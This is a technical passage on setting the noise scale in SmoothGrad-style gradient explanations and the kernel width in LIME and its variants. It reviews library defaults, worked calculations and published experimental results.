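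Later papers mostly stay within the 10 to 20% range. Mehrpanah and colleagues used 10% for their SmoothGrad baseline, and Ye and Farnia used 15% in their retraining comparisons. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, used 20% and described it as the recommended value. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, also used 20%, because SmoothGrad produced its best explanations at that level in most of their experiments. Their scores included how many of the top pixels fell on the object. These scores are better evidence than inspection by eye, but they don't show that 20% noise suits a question about small changes.

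### Library defaults and their units

Some libraries expect σ as a share of the input range, while others expect σ itself, in whatever units the input has.

Zennit and the R package innsight default to a relative noise level of 0.1, with 20 and 50 copies respectively. Captum and SignXAI default to an absolute σ of 1.0, with 5 and 16 copies respectively. Xplique defaults to an absolute σ of 0.2, with 50 copies. Its documentation advises about 20% of the input range, which is 0.4 for inputs between −1 and 1, but users have to make that adjustment themselves.

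Rescaling the pixels can greatly change the relative noise level that an absolute σ represents. Standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225, which stretches each channel's range from 1 to about 4.4.

| Pixel values | Relative level at σ = 0.2 | Relative level at σ = 1.0 | σ for a 10–20% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.1–0.2 |
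| −1 to 1 | 10% | 50% | 0.2–0.4 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 25.5–51 |
| ImageNet-normalised | about 4.5% | about 22% | 0.44–0.89 |

Captum's default is therefore close to the usual rule for normalised ImageNet inputs, but far too large for pixels between 0 and 1, where 62% of the noisy values for a mid-grey pixel would fall outside the valid range. One way to avoid the conversion is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. The explainer then adds noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, so σ = 0.2 is again 20% of the input range.

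Relative levels are also ambiguous, because "the range" can mean the range of one image or of all valid inputs. Bykov and colleagues use the image's own minimum and maximum, whereas Zhou and colleagues use the limits of the dataset. For a foggy photograph with pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6, a level of 10% means σ = 0.02 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second. Readers can't tell which definition a paper used if it reports only "10% noise".

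Choosing σ takes more care for tables than for images, because Captum applies the same σ to every feature in an input tensor, even if the columns have different units. The analyst can rescale the columns first or pass them as separate tensors, each with its own σ.

Noise can't be added to words directly, so for text Interpreto adds it to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a language model. An example in its documentation uses a noise level of 0.01 and 50 copies. Embeddings, unlike pixels, have no natural minimum and maximum, so the 10 to 20% rule doesn't apply. A noisy embedding also generally matches no actual token, so the method measures how the model responds to inputs that no text could produce.

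Implementations can give different results with the same settings. Zennit's *Using Attributors* explains that the first "noisy" copy is always the original input, so with the default of n = 20 copies, the plain gradient makes up 5% of the average. Consider the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) at x = 0, where the plain slope is 3 and the smoothed slope at σ = 0.2 is 1. Zennit's expected result would be 1.1. The difference shrinks as n grows, but repeating the run with the same n does not reveal it.

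### How far the noisy copies lie from the image

A σ that looks small for one pixel can produce copies a long way from the original image. With d input values, a typical copy lies at a distance of about σ√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. With pixels between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, the typical distance is

0.15 × 388 ≈ 58

An all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart. The distance between the original image and a noisy copy barely varies from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2, or 0.1. In practice, no copy lies within 57 of the original. A SmoothGrad map at this σ therefore averages gradients over a thin shell around the image and includes none from points close to it.

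Along any single direction fixed in advance, however, the noise moves the image by only about 0.15. For example, raising every pixel by 0.15 moves the image by 58, as far as the noise does. But the noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so a copy's average brightness differs from the original's by only about 0.15/388, or 0.0004. The copies are heavily speckled but barely change in brightness, so the map may poorly predict the effect of brightening the image.

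For this reason, matching σ to the size of the change in question works directly only when the change affects each pixel independently, as sensor noise does. Brightening changes all the pixels together, so an engineer who wants to know its effect should run the model on brightened copies instead of adding independent noise of the same size to each pixel.

### Noisy copies unlike the data

A person can still recognise the gazelle behind 15% noise, but a network that was not trained on such noise may not. Bykov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% lowered classification accuracy significantly. They hypothesise that this helps explain why SmoothGrad works, because some noisy copies cross the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another and the gradients are steep and informative.

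Mehrpanah and colleagues tracked the predictive entropy of a ResNet50 network, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes, as they increased the noise. Entropy rose at first, then fell on ImageNet and levelled off on the food dataset Food101, although it should keep rising towards its maximum as noise destroys the image. They think this probably happened because the images no longer resembled the training data and because larger input values produced larger outputs before the final probability step, which makes a network overconfident. The maps also looked worse beyond the point where entropy stopped rising.

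Whether off-data copies are a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know. The model's mistakes on noisy images are relevant to how it behaves under heavy noise, but an analyst who wants to know how it uses ordinary photographs may get a map that mostly describes those mistakes. Computing the gradients already requires running the model on each copy, so the analyst can check how common the mistakes are without running it again, by recording the share of copies the model still assigns to the original class and the average probability of that class.

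People who build their own models can also train them with noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps less speckled even without SmoothGrad, and that using both gave the most coherent maps. Training with noise also makes noisy copies more like the training data. But it changes the model, so it can't help explain one that is already in use.

### Keeping the noise inside the valid range

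Gaussian noise can also push a pixel value outside the valid range, below black or above white. If pixel values are spread evenly over that range, the share of invalid values is roughly 0.8 times the relative noise level, or 16% at a level of 20%. Zhou and colleagues measured 12.6% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They also report some invalid values for every photograph, which would happen at almost any σ because each noisy copy has so many pixels.

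They blame these values for the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps even with many copies, and propose a method called AdaptGrad that gives each pixel its own σ:

1. Find the distance m from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the valid range.
2. Choose a confidence level c, which sets the chance of staying in the range. They recommend 0.95.
3. Set the pixel's noise scale to m / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2)), where erfinv is the inverse of the error function. For c = 0.95 this is m/2.24.
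4. Average the gradients over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad.

The formula is stricter than the stated aim. Dividing m by 1.96 would give a 5% chance of leaving the range, while dividing by 2.24 limits the chance to 2.5%. The amount of computation is the same as for SmoothGrad.

AdaptGrad achieves its aim, but it makes σ depend on how bright a pixel is. With values between 0 and 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a dark pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a fully black or white pixel gets no noise. The map still gives the best linear approximation over the region the noise covers, but that region is an odd one, because probably nobody wants to know about large changes to the grey pixels and none to the white ones.

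Most of the evidence concerns how the maps look. On a VGG16 network, AdaptGrad's maps had a sparseness score of 0.561, compared with 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. Sparseness measures how much of the total attribution falls on a few pixels, so a map could score well while highlighting the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are only indirect evidence, and they report no removal test.

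The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invalid values either. For evenly spread pixel values, AdaptGrad's average σ is about 11% of the range, but the SmoothGrad maps used 20%, so some of the improvement in detail may come from using less noise. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 11% would help settle this. The two checks on MNIST digits have a similar weakness. AdaptGrad scored almost the same as the plain gradient on both, which is unsurprising because most MNIST pixels are black and receive almost no noise.

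A simpler fix is to clip each noisy value to the valid range. Clipped noise isn't Gaussian, so the equivalence with C-LIME and the other results that assume Gaussian noise no longer hold exactly.

### Choosing the scale by cosine similarity

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter and propose choosing the σ whose filter best matches the network. They measure the match by the cosine similarity between the model's power and the filter's weights across frequencies. This σ is supposed to extract the most information about the model, though they stress that a person may not find that information relevant.

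In practice, nobody has to calculate the model's frequencies:

1. Increase the noise until the predictive entropy starts to behave abnormally. Take the scale just before this as the cutoff, and call it σ = 1.
2. At each of several scales up to the cutoff, compute a SmoothGrad-Squared map and add up its scores.
3. Multiply each total by σ^(5/2) and choose the scale with the largest product. This can be done for a whole dataset, an image or a single pixel.

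The justification depends on the paper's formula for squared gradients, which is wrong for the reasons given earlier. Without that formula, the product has no clear connection to information. For a linear model, the squared gradient is the same at every σ, so the product keeps growing and the rule always selects the cutoff. The same happens for a pure ripple, because its mean squared gradient levels off instead of falling to zero. The product can peak below the cutoff only if the squared gradient eventually falls faster than σ^(−5/2), as it might when noise overwhelms the image. In that case, the rule may be selecting the scale at which the network stops responding to the image.

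The exponent is also doubtful. The derivation drops a factor of σ from the Gaussian's spectrum, and restoring it changes the multiplier for a measured squared gradient to σ^(3/2). This would shift any peak towards smaller scales.

Readers need to convert the numbers before reusing them. For one example image, the paper reports an optimum of 0.5, which means half the cutoff, not 50% of the pixel range. SmoothGrad adds noise to the full image, but the similarity calculation blends the image with the noise, so the image fades as the noise grows. Mehrpanah and colleagues blend them because adding noise also enlarges the input values, which interferes with the measurement.

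They evaluated the rule with deletion and insertion tests, one pixel at a time, on 10,000 ImageNet images. A lower deletion score is better.

| Explanation | Deletion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.213 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10% noise | 0.209 | 0.157 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen for each image | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| SpectralLens (average over many σ) | 0.149 | 0.169 |

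On ViT-B/16, a transformer network, choosing σ for each image improved on the 10% rule, and the insertion score, for which higher is better, also rose from 0.375 to 0.412. On ResNet50, the deletion score got worse and fell behind even ordinary SmoothGrad's. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that their per-image rule makes explanations consistent without compromising performance, but the ResNet50 deletion result contradicts this. They also say they ran these tests to check their theory, not to rank methods.

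The similarity rule's main benefit is that two analysts who follow it should arrive at nearly the same σ. A convention such as "always use 10%" also provides this consistency, with much less computation, because the similarity rule requires gradients at many noise scales for each image as well as a search for the cutoff.

### Averaging over many scales

SpectralLens, the other proposal from Mehrpanah and colleagues, draws σ at random between 0 and the cutoff instead of using a single value. It computes squared gradients at noisy copies of the image and averages them over both the copies and the scales. Sampling stopped once the estimates changed by less than 0.005, after 256 samples per image on average. On both networks, SpectralLens has better deletion scores than using the σ chosen for each image, though plain SmoothGrad-Squared at 10% still does best on ResNet50.

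The average still depends on the cutoff and on how often each σ is drawn. Mehrpanah and colleagues draw all values equally often for simplicity. For the cube f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the mean squared gradient is 27σ⁴, so averaging from 0 up to a cutoff S gives 27S⁴/5. Doubling the cutoff multiplies this average by 16. For such a function, the largest scales contribute most of the average, even though all scales are drawn equally often.

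Averaging also hides the noise scale at which a pixel matters. A pixel that affects the output only under heavy noise can get the same score as one that matters under slight noise. To recover the scale, the paper adds a second map, ArgLens, which shows the σ at which each pixel's squared gradient is largest. It interprets a low σ as a sign that the pixel's influence comes from high frequencies and is less robust.

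That reading isn't reliable, because the value also depends on where the input sits on a wave. For f(x) = A sin(ωx), the mean squared gradient is

(A²ω²/2) · [1 + cos(2ωx) · exp(−2σ²ω²)]

At x = 0, where the wave is steepest, this is largest at σ = 0. At the crest, where the frequency is the same, it keeps rising with σ, so ArgLens would show the largest scale available.

Averaging over scales makes more sense when the analyst is unsure how large the relevant changes are. Suppose a change of size s has probability p(s), and let w_s be the signed SmoothGrad map at scale s. From the earlier result on mismatched scales, the expected squared error of any slopes w is a constant plus

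Σₛ p(s) · s² · ‖w − w_s‖²

The best single explanation is therefore an average of the maps w_s with weights proportional to p(s) · s². For the rippled line at x = 0, with changes of size 0.05 and 0.2 equally likely, the slopes are 2.21 and 1.00, and their weighted average is 1.07. This is close to the slope for the larger changes because they can cause larger errors. If an analyst wants errors to count relative to the size of the change, the weights are p(s) and the average is 1.61. SpectralLens gives neither value because it first squares the gradients, which discards their signs.

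### Adding noise to the weights

Bykov and colleagues take a different route with NoiseGrad, which leaves the input alone and perturbs the model. It multiplies every weight in the network by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient at the original input, and averages over several perturbed networks. This avoids off-data images, but introduces a noise scale for the weights, which users choose by measuring accuracy:

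1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled test data, and note the accuracy of random guessing.
2. Add noise to the weights and measure the accuracy again.
3. Adjust the noise until the model has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. With ten classes and an original accuracy of 90%, the target is 86%.

The 5% figure comes from experiments on a dataset made by pasting handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs. The backgrounds carry no information about the digit, so a good explanation of an accurate network should highlight the digit. For several network architectures, the maps highlighted the digit better until accuracy had fallen by about 5%, then got worse.

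With this setting, 83.5% of the top-ranked pixels fell in the box around the digit, compared with 82.6% for SmoothGrad at 20% noise and 73.2% for the plain gradient. NoiseGrad's gain over SmoothGrad was small on this measure but much larger on input stability, where its maps had a max-sensitivity of 0.022 against SmoothGrad's 0.059 (lower is better). A combined method, FusionGrad, did slightly better on both scores by using 10% input noise and then adding weight noise until the accuracy target is met. Bykov and colleagues found ten samples enough for each kind of noise, but each NoiseGrad sample takes more computation because a network usually has more weights than inputs.

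NoiseGrad's maps describe an average over models similar to the one in use. They may help show what such models have in common, although randomly changing the weights is not the same as retraining on new data. They are unsuitable for predicting how one particular model responds when its input changes by a given amount. For a linear model, NoiseGrad returns the original weights on average at any noise level, so changing the noise level doesn't widen or narrow its neighbourhood in the input space.

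SmoothGrad usually did best at 20% noise, where accuracy on noisy images had already fallen significantly. The experiments therefore don't support choosing the best σ by increasing it until accuracy drops by the 5% target. That target would still give a sensible warning level for off-data copies.

### From the question to a setting

None of these methods uses the user's question to set the noise scale. AdaptGrad keeps pixel values valid, the similarity rule is meant to match a frequency spectrum, and NoiseGrad's rule is designed to produce a drop in accuracy that accompanied good localisation on one dataset. If the question involves changes of a known size, that size is a better starting point.

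Suppose an engineer wants to know which pixels make a prediction sensitive to camera noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels out of 255. For pixel values between 0 and 1, σ should be 5/255, or about 0.02. After ImageNet normalisation it becomes 0.02/0.225, or about 0.087, which is the value to give Captum. In Zennit the relative noise level would be 0.02 for an image that uses the full range. The 10 to 20% rule would make the noise five to ten times too large for this question. The engineer should then check how many copies keep the original class, and double the number of copies until the scores stop changing much. If many copies change class, σ is still right, because the model is that sensitive to the camera's noise.

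Sometimes the research question doesn't determine σ, as when a researcher mainly wants maps that stay similar after retraining. The researcher can train two networks on separate halves of the data and look for the smallest σ at which their maps agree well enough for the purpose. A larger σ would lose detail in exchange for stability the researcher doesn't need. This method takes at least two training runs, and the resulting σ may not suit another architecture or dataset, but it measures the property the researcher wants.

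## Setting the neighbourhood width in LIME and its variants

SmoothGrad and C-LIME have one scale to set, but standard LIME has two. These are the spread of the perturbed samples and the kernel width κ, which controls how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from the input. Most users change only the kernel width. A narrower kernel gives distant samples less weight without moving any samples closer to the input, so the fit depends on fewer samples.

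### What the software does by default

For tabular data, LIME's documentation lists 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 2.37 for 10 features. The samples come from a Gaussian with each feature's standard deviation in the training data, which is a noise scale of 1 once the features are standardised. By default, the Gaussian is centred on the training mean rather than the input, and the software sorts continuous features into quartiles before the fit.

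Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed this default implementation and give the weight of a sample at distance D as

exp(−D²/(2κ²))

Other papers use different formulas, so their widths are not interchangeable. *GLIME* leaves out the factor of 2, so its width equals √2 · κ. *OptiLIME* divides D² by the width rather than its square, so a width of 0.3 there means κ ≈ 0.39.

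Papers also disagree about the default width. For d features, Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), their earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) gives 0.75d, and *S-LIME* gives 0.75. With 10 features, these formulas produce widths of 2.74, 7.5 and 0.75, while the documented default is 2.37. Anyone copying a width from a paper should first check which formula it comes from.

### How the two scales combine

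Suppose we turn off the quartile bins, standardise the features and draw the samples around the input. The density of samples at distance D is proportional to exp(−D²/2). Multiplying by the weight gives

exp(−D²/2) · exp(−D²/(2κ²)) = exp(−(1 + 1/κ²) · D²/2)

This is again a Gaussian shape, with standard deviation

effective spread = 1/√(1 + 1/κ²)

With enough samples and no penalty, LIME therefore returns the same coefficients as C-LIME with σ set to the effective spread. The effective spread is always below 1, the spread of the samples, so the kernel can only narrow the neighbourhood.

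Narrowing it this way wastes samples. A common measure of the waste is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Write r for 1/κ². The average weight is (1 + r)^(−d/2) and the average squared weight is (1 + 2r)^(−d/2), so the effective share of the samples is about

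[(1 + 2r)/(1 + r)²]^(d/2)

By default, LIME draws the samples around the data mean instead. The centre of the weighted samples then lies a fraction r/(1 + r) of the way from the data mean to the input. The effective sample size also falls, because fewer samples land near the input. The table shows both cases for 10 features and 5,000 samples. The last two columns assume the default centring and an input at a typical distance from the mean (√10).

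| Kernel width κ | Effective spread | Effective samples, drawn around the input | Effective samples, drawn around the mean | Centre of the cloud, from the mean (0%) to the input (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.92 | about 4,460 | about 3,660 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | about 1,190 | about 220 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | about 30 | about 1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | none | none | 99% |

At the default width, the kernel barely narrows the neighbourhood, so the explanation covers almost the whole spread of the data. With the default centring, the region it describes is also centred much nearer to the average data point than to the input. More features make this worse. With 50 features, the centre is only 3% of the way from the average data point to the input. Setting `sample_around_instance=True` corrects the centre but leaves the neighbourhood just as wide.

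A narrow kernel, by contrast, leaves too few effective samples. At κ = 0.5, about 30 effective samples have to determine 11 coefficients (10 slopes and an intercept). With 20 features and the same κ, the formula gives 0.2 effective samples out of 5,000.

At κ = 0.1, the nearest of the 5,000 samples is typically at a distance of about 1 from the input and has a weight of about 10⁻²². Only the input itself, which LIME includes as the first row of its data, has a non-negligible weight. One point cannot determine a slope, so LIME's default ridge penalty pushes every coefficient to zero.

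### What the width means with quartile bins

With the bins on, LIME replaces each feature by a yes-or-no variable: whether the sample's value lies in the same quartile as the input's. D is then the square root of the number of features for which the answer is no. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients that this version approaches with many samples and no penalty. At a very large width, their formula for feature j can be rearranged to

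(average output when feature j is in the input's quartile) − (average output when it is in another quartile)

with all the other features varying over their full range. Taking κ towards zero in the same formula gives the same difference, but with the other features staying in the input's own quartiles. So the bins decide how far feature j moves, and the width decides only how far the *other* features move with it.

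If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the effects of changes in the other features cancel and the coefficients are the same at every width, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out for linear models. When features interact, the width can change a coefficient's sign. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · (x₂ − 1) with standardised features, at an input where both are in the top quartile. With a narrow kernel, x₂ stays in that quartile, where it averages more than 1, so raising x₁ raises the output. With a wide kernel, x₂ averages about 0, so raising x₁ lowers the output.

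Garreau and von Luxburg saw such a sign change for one of the first four features of a model trained on wine data. They call it worrying because a user could read the same feature as helping or hurting the prediction depending on κ. They advise using a large width and consider the default satisfactory. A large width keeps the coefficients away from zero, but the explanation then averages over nearly every value the other features can take, which makes it hard to call local.

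They also state that every coefficient goes to zero as κ shrinks. This conflicts with their own result for linear models, where κ has no effect, and with the limit above, which is generally not zero. The zeros in their experiment probably come from the ridge penalty, which they left at its default of 1.

With 10 features and the default width, for any one feature the kernel raises the weighted share of samples in the input's quartile from 25% to 26.7%. The method uses only each feature's quartile, so two inputs in the same quartiles get the same explanation apart from sampling error, and no kernel width can make the explanation specific to a smaller region.

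Using more bins makes each one narrower but can cause a different failure. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg explained a central input to a linear model with 10 features, using training data drawn evenly between −10 and 10. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins but all nearly zero with five, because the input sat in the middle bin and the effects of the bins on either side cancelled. For estimating a local slope, it is better to turn the bins off.

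### Whether a narrower kernel helps

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether LIME's linear model matches a classifier near the input. They first trained a random forest on a two-feature dataset whose two classes form interlocking half-moons. At three scattered inputs, LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes even though the forest's nearest boundaries ran in quite different directions.

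The default centring would produce this pattern. With two standardised, continuous features, the default κ is 1.06, so the weighted samples are centred about halfway between the data mean and the input, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Explanations at different inputs therefore share much of their data.

Laugel and colleagues scored the fit by drawing points uniformly from a small ball around each input and comparing the linear model's scores with the forest's predicted classes. They used AUC, the probability that the linear model ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared three methods: LIME at its default width, LIME at a smaller width tuned for each dataset, and their own method, which finds the nearest point of the opposite class and samples uniformly around it.

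| Dataset | Default width | Reduced width | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Reducing the width closed most of the gap on the half-moons, where the paper's example used κ = 0.5. On the four real datasets it gained at most 0.03 and lost 0.02 on the tennis data. These results are roughly in line with the effective sample sizes. With two features and samples drawn around the input, κ = 0.5 still gives an effective sample size of 36% of the number drawn, but this share shrinks rapidly as features are added.

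Laugel and colleagues conclude that the sampling should centre on the decision boundary. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because their method changes both the centre and the spread of the samples. A comparison with equally narrow sampling around the input would show how much the move to the boundary adds.

The score also suits their method, because a linear model can only rank two classes correctly if it has information about where they meet. That boundary matters to someone who asks how a loan could be approved, but explaining how the predicted probability responds to small changes in this application requires samples centred on the application itself.

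### Why fit and stability seem to conflict

*OptiLIME* treats the width as a trade-off between R² and the stability of the coefficients over repeated runs on the same input. In its main experiment, the black box is a degree-5 polynomial in one feature, fitted to 20 points from the curve y = x · sin(x) + 10. At every point of the dataset, R² fell and stability rose as the width grew.

The search procedure relies on these trends:

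1. The user sets a target R², such as 0.9.
2. The program scores each width by its R² if that is below the target. If R² is above the target, the score is twice the target minus R². The score therefore peaks where R² equals the target.
3. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for noisy functions, tries some random widths and then refines the most promising ones.

If R² always falls as width increases, the search returns the widest neighbourhood that still meets the target, and so the most stable explanation that meets it. On the single-feature example with a target of 0.9, the search returned a width of about 0.3.

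*OptiLIME* also applies the procedure to a model of mortality risk with 79 features, trained on health records of 14,407 people. An extra year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old, for whom the search chose a narrower kernel. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

*S-LIME* reports less regular results for its wine-classifying random forest, for which the explanation's coefficients all vanished at κ = 0.1. With binning turned off, raising κ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines plotted, R² never exceeded about 0.6 and did not always rise or fall consistently as the width changed.

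Three differences between the experiments account for most of the disagreement:

- **Number of features.** With one feature and κ = 0.1, 5,000 samples drawn around the input still amount to about 700 effective ones. With 10 features they amount to none.
- **Shape of the model.** A polynomial looks straighter the closer one looks, so R² approaches 1 wherever its slope isn't zero. A random forest is flat between steps, so a very small neighbourhood has no slope to find.
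- **Penalty.** *OptiLIME* recommends fitting without a ridge penalty. With LIME's default penalty, a fit that has almost no weighted data returns zeros.

R² does not always fall as σ grows, even for smooth models. For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) at x = 0, the best line's R² falls from 0.95 at σ = 0.05 to 0.79 at 0.1, then rises to 0.89 at 0.2 and 0.995 at 1, as the trend becomes much larger than the ripples. A search for an R² of 0.9 therefore has two solutions, near σ = 0.06 and σ = 0.21, and the scoring rule does not make it choose the wider one.

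A high R² also does not show that the neighbourhood is the right one. *OptiLIME* measures R² over the same neighbourhood whose width it varies, so the R² measures how close to linear the model is there. This is useful to someone who wants to know how wide a neighbourhood a linear description can cover. If the question is about changes of a known size, that size determines the width, whatever the R².

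### The default width for images

For images, LIME divides the picture into patches called super-pixels and replaces random patches with a reference colour such as black. Its documentation gives a default width of 0.25 and 1,000 samples.

*GLIME* attributes LIME's instability to this small width, which makes nearly all the sample weights vanishingly small. When half of an image's 20 patches are off, for example, the sample's weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The paper tested LIME on a ResNet18 network's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches between seeds. At a width of 0.25, the overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, and R² was close to zero. Removing the weights improved the overlap, and removing the penalty improved it slightly.

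That calculation uses Euclidean distance, whereas LIME's documented default for images is cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 here. With half the patches off, the cosine distance is 1 − √½ ≈ 0.29, and the weight is

exp(−0.29²/(2 · 0.25²)) ≈ 0.5

A width of 0.25 is therefore moderate with cosine distance but extreme with Euclidean distance. The near-zero R² suggests that the experiments also used Euclidean distance. Users who keep the cosine default are unlikely to see R² fall this low.

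The paper's remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. Instead of switching patches off half the time and then discounting most of the results, GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability

1/(1 + exp(−1/width²))

and weights all samples equally. With enough samples this gives the same explanation as LIME. It is the counterpart, for patches, of drawing Gaussian samples directly at the effective spread.

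*GLIME* reports stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25, but this stability may only reflect a lack of altered images. Under the formula, each patch disappears with a probability of about 1 in 9 million at this width, so 2,048 samples of a 20-patch image would have only a 0.5% chance of including even one altered image. If the program followed the formula, almost every run used only copies of the original, and a fit to identical images gives all patches the same score whatever the seed. The paper's bound for GLIME-Binomial is consistent with this, since it contains a factor of exp(4/width²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ here. At a width of 1, each patch disappears 27% of the time, which gives the method altered images to learn from.

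### Drawing samples at the intended scale

C-LIME and, for tables, *S-LIME* avoid the kernel by adding Gaussian noise at the intended scale. For images, *S-LIME* fades patches instead of switching them off:

1. Draw a number z between 1 − σ and 1 for each patch.
2. Replace the patch by a blend of z parts original and 1 − z parts black.
3. Run the model on the blended images and fit a linear model to its outputs, with the numbers z as features.

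With σ = 0.01, no patch fades by more than 1%. With σ = 1, patches fade by anything from nothing to completely black.

As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach a gradient, provided the model is differentiable and the fit uses all features. For tabular data, this is the ordinary gradient at the input. For images, it is the rate at which the output changes as a patch brightens from black to its original colours. By the chain rule, this rate is each pixel's gradient times its difference from black, summed over the patch. A patch that is already black therefore scores zero at every σ, even if the network relies on its being black. Gaussian noise on the pixels avoids this problem because it needs no reference colour.

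The gain from *S-LIME* over kernel weighting is large for smooth models. For small neural networks on tabular data, *S-LIME* reached an R² of 0.97 on Diabetes and 0.79 on Compas, while LIME at its own best width reached 0.72 and 0.31. For a ResNet on time series from the FordA dataset, R² rose from 0.10 with LIME to 0.73 with *S-LIME*. Among the smooth models, only a VGG16 network on handwritten digits showed no gain, with an R² of 0.56 for *S-LIME* and 0.57 for LIME.

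These comparisons favour *S-LIME* somewhat, because each method's R² is measured on its own neighbourhood and *S-LIME*'s smaller neighbourhood is easier to fit. The tests on models with known features are more convincing. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, *S-LIME* found all of the features the model used, while LIME found 52%.

The best σ can vary widely between inputs. For three time series explained on the same ResNet, R² peaked at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression, the same σ was best for all three. A single σ chosen for its average R² over a dataset can therefore be poor for an individual prediction by a complex model.

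*GLIME* also has a Gaussian version, and tested its explanations on points from balls of different radii around the input. Fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than σ. We should expect some gap, because σ is a distance per feature and a radius is a total distance. Points spread evenly through a ball of radius R in d dimensions have a standard deviation of R/√(d + 2) per feature. For 10 features, σ = 0.5 roughly corresponds to a radius of 1.7, so an analyst who reads σ as a radius would make the neighbourhood far too wide.

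Direct sampling doesn't prevent the zeros that random forests give at small σ. It also brought little benefit on the tabular data in the *S-LIME* experiments on decision trees, where it found the right features about as often as LIME did.

It also can't handle raw text, because a word can't be changed by 1%. LIME explains text by deleting words, so the smallest possible change is one deletion. The width can still affect the explanation. In one document examined in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, including at the default. For text, it is more informative to choose what fraction of the words to delete from each sample, such as one in ten.

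### Choosing a width for a table

SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, argues that any definition of the neighbourhood is arbitrary without prior information. The user's question often provides that information. For example, if a loan applicant asks about income changes of around £5,000, and income has a standard deviation of £15,000 in the training data, σ should be a third in standardised units.

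An analyst who has to keep LIME's software can get this effective spread by turning off the bins, sampling around the input and setting

κ = σ/√(1 − σ²) ≈ 0.35

With 10 features, however, the 5,000 weighted samples would have an effective sample size of only about 2, so matching 5,000 samples drawn directly at σ would take more than 12 million weighted ones. Drawing samples directly, as C-LIME does, takes far less computation and only a few lines of code.

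An analyst who writes the sampler can also set a separate σ for each feature. A single kernel width would set every feature's σ to a third of its standard deviation, even though the applicant's age and number of dependants may not change at all. The analyst can hold those features fixed and leave them out of the fit, then set σ to £5,000 for income and to a suitable amount for savings or debt.

If users cannot change the software's kernel, it is worth checking the effective sample size before interpreting the coefficients. This takes one line of code to compute from the weights. If the result is not many times the number of coefficients, the kernel is too narrow for the samples.

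## Running and reporting a sensitivity analysis on the noise scale

A sensitivity analysis on the noise scale computes the same explanation at several values of σ and records what changes. If the user's question already determines σ, the analysis tests whether the conclusion depends on that exact value. If not, it can provide evidence for choosing one. The result depends on what the analyst measures, and some common measures give better scores at very small or very large σ for reasons that have little to do with the model.

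### A grid of images

The simplest way to report the analysis is with a set of pictures. Smilkov and colleagues arranged their five gazelle photographs in a grid, with one photograph per row and one noise level per column, starting at 0%. A second grid covered five MNIST digits, using 100 noisy copies per map.

A grid lets readers judge the maps for themselves, but five photographs of one class can't show how much the results vary across inputs. Plotting software also usually rescales each map to the same brightness range, so a map looks the same even if all its scores shrink tenfold.

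Sampling error also differs between columns, even when they all use the same n. Speckle at a high noise level may therefore be a reason to use more copies rather than to lower σ.

### A few values on one dataset

Agarwal and colleagues instead reported numerical results. On the bankruptcy data, they computed explanations at σ² = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so σ ranged from 0.1 to 1 in standardised units. One plot shows the distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations as n grows, and two more show the input stability of each method. All three use L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between scores. An appendix repeats the sweep on simulated data with two features.

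They also trained the network for 16 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 60, which lowered its accuracy from 96% to 86%. The weaker network's explanations converged more slowly, so a value of n that suffices for one version of a model may be too small for another.

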